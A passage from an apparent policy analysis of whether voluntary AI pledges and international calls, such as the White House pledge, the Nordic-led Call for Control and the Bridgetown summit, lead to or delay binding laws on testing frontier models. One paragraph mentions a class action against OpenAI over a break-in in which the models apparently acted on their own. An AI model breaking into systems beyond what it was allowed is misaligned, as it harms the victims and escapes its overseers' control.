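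Informal power also tends not to reach the companies that train models. A central bank can put pressure on a bank, and the bank can question its suppliers, but the company hosting the model may be in another country and hold no licence. Only four of the survey's industry-specific provisions concern testing a general-purpose model itself, and none is enforceable. By contrast, a developer must take notice of a regulator that can fine it or keep its model off the market. But only two of the 136 provisions on testing and verification place a binding duty on the model's developer, one in the EU and one in South Korea.

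International texts seldom have such a regulator behind them. The G7 and the OECD do not issue licences. Their guidance gains this kind of force only when a national authority adopts it and makes clear to companies that they should expect questions about it.

### When a pledge takes the place of a law

The White House pledge of September 2026 is the best example of a voluntary text offered instead of legislation. Duball writes that the United States will "stick to a self-regulatory framework", and quotes President Trump praising developers' "tremendous self-policing".

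In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about Washington's role. Two months later Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a pledge that includes independent audits but creates no such body. United opposition from the leading developers was therefore not what stopped a federal law that summer.

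Even with the pledge, the companies are still subject to law. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws applied to harm caused by chatbots. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs cite California's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the models acted on their own. Even a company that would rather have no regulation might come to prefer a clear federal statute to years of such cases.

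It is hard to show that pledges delay laws, because bills also stall without them. Experts in Chile and Canada explained their doubts about new AI laws without blaming pledges. Chile's AI bill has been before its legislature since 2024. Two Chilean experts told the survey's researchers that they did not expect it to pass in its present form, because academics, companies and civil-society groups had all opposed the government's text and the new administration did not support it. In Canada, an expert said that the voluntary code for AI companies carried little weight because major frontier developers had not signed it. The expert did not expect a general AI law to follow, but attributed this to the government's wish to commercialise AI.

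California, too, passed its law two years after companies made their first promises to the White House, so those promises did not stop the state from legislating. Congress might, and Duball notes that it has already tried to override state AI laws. If it succeeded and put no federal rules in their place, companies would no longer have a legal duty to publish a safety framework, only their promise to have one. That would be worse than delay, and opponents of state laws could cite the White House pledge as proof that the public was still protected.

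### Non-binding calls for binding rules

Some governments have used voluntary texts to ask for law. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a statement calling for control of the most advanced AI models. The copy in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not among them.

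The leaders who signed ask companies to include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" in their safety protocols. A company can require its own staff to run tests, but only a government can require every developer to do so, and the leaders did not promise to pass such laws. Their boldest request is that United Nations members consider creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

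Many of the signatories could have started with laws in their own countries. Eight of the countries belong to the EU, where the AI Act already requires testing of the most capable models. The survey of twenty jurisdictions covers six of the others, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and found no binding duty on developers to test their models in any of them. Kenya does have a bill that would impose duties on developers. South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy in April, five months before its president signed the call.

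These countries do have an excuse, because the leading developers are mostly American or Chinese and might leave a small market whose government demanded its own tests. If twenty countries made the same demand together, leaving would cost a company much more. The call may be a first step towards such a joint demand, but each government would still have to pass a law, and the signatories set no date.

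Two months later, on 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it should include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that cannot evaluate AI themselves. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year.

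A year is realistic for a non-binding framework, since the OECD wrote its principles in about that time. It is far too short for a treaty that needs ratification, and Guterres did not specify which he meant. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold states to the deadline.

The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is another voluntary text. Xinhua describes it as a request for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the Call for Control. Xinhua also reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. One non-binding text had influenced another, which is some diplomatic progress but doesn't yet oblige developers to do anything.

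Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was one of two leaders at Bridgetown who suggested ways to make companies comply without waiting for a treaty. She wanted buyers to have a "kill switch", a right to cut off a model in an emergency, as a condition of sale. This approach again relies on procurement, and Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would have more success if its neighbours demanded the same clause. Mottley also said that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

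President Macron went further in a video message, arguing that companies should have to accept the Paris declaration's principles to gain access to markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by then. His proposal would make a voluntary text close to law for any developer that wanted European customers. France could hardly impose this condition alone, because the EU sets the rules for its common market. The condition would also be easy to meet, because the developers' promises in Paris are so loosely worded. To change what developers do, governments would first have to decide what independent evaluation means and when a developer may refuse it.

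### What favours law and what favours delay

Voluntary guidance gains legal force most readily where a binding law already exists but lacks detail. The EU had a statute that needed a code, American courts and regulators have to decide what "reasonable" security is, and the Emirati central bank could already withdraw licences. In each case officials could give a voluntary text some force without persuading a legislature to pass a new law. Most of the countries that signed the Call for Control have no such law, so officials there can't do the same with even a well-written text.

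A voluntary text is also more likely to lead to law if its wording is specific and companies already accept it. Standards bodies could reuse the security guidelines because they list actions that a company can take and an auditor can check. California could require frameworks partly because large developers already had them. But a legislature that waits for companies to accept a rule will mostly get rules that place little burden on them, as California did.

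A voluntary pledge is more likely to delay a law when the government offering it opposes a law and can also stop others from passing one. The White House opposes a law, and Congress could still give it the power to stop others. Setting a date for the pledge to expire, or for a law to replace it if audits have not begun, would make it much harder to use the pledge for delay. None of the international texts for frontier developers sets such a date.

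Job losses are the subject on which voluntary texts are least likely to lead to legal duties for developers, because the texts contain hardly anything about them for a legislature to copy.
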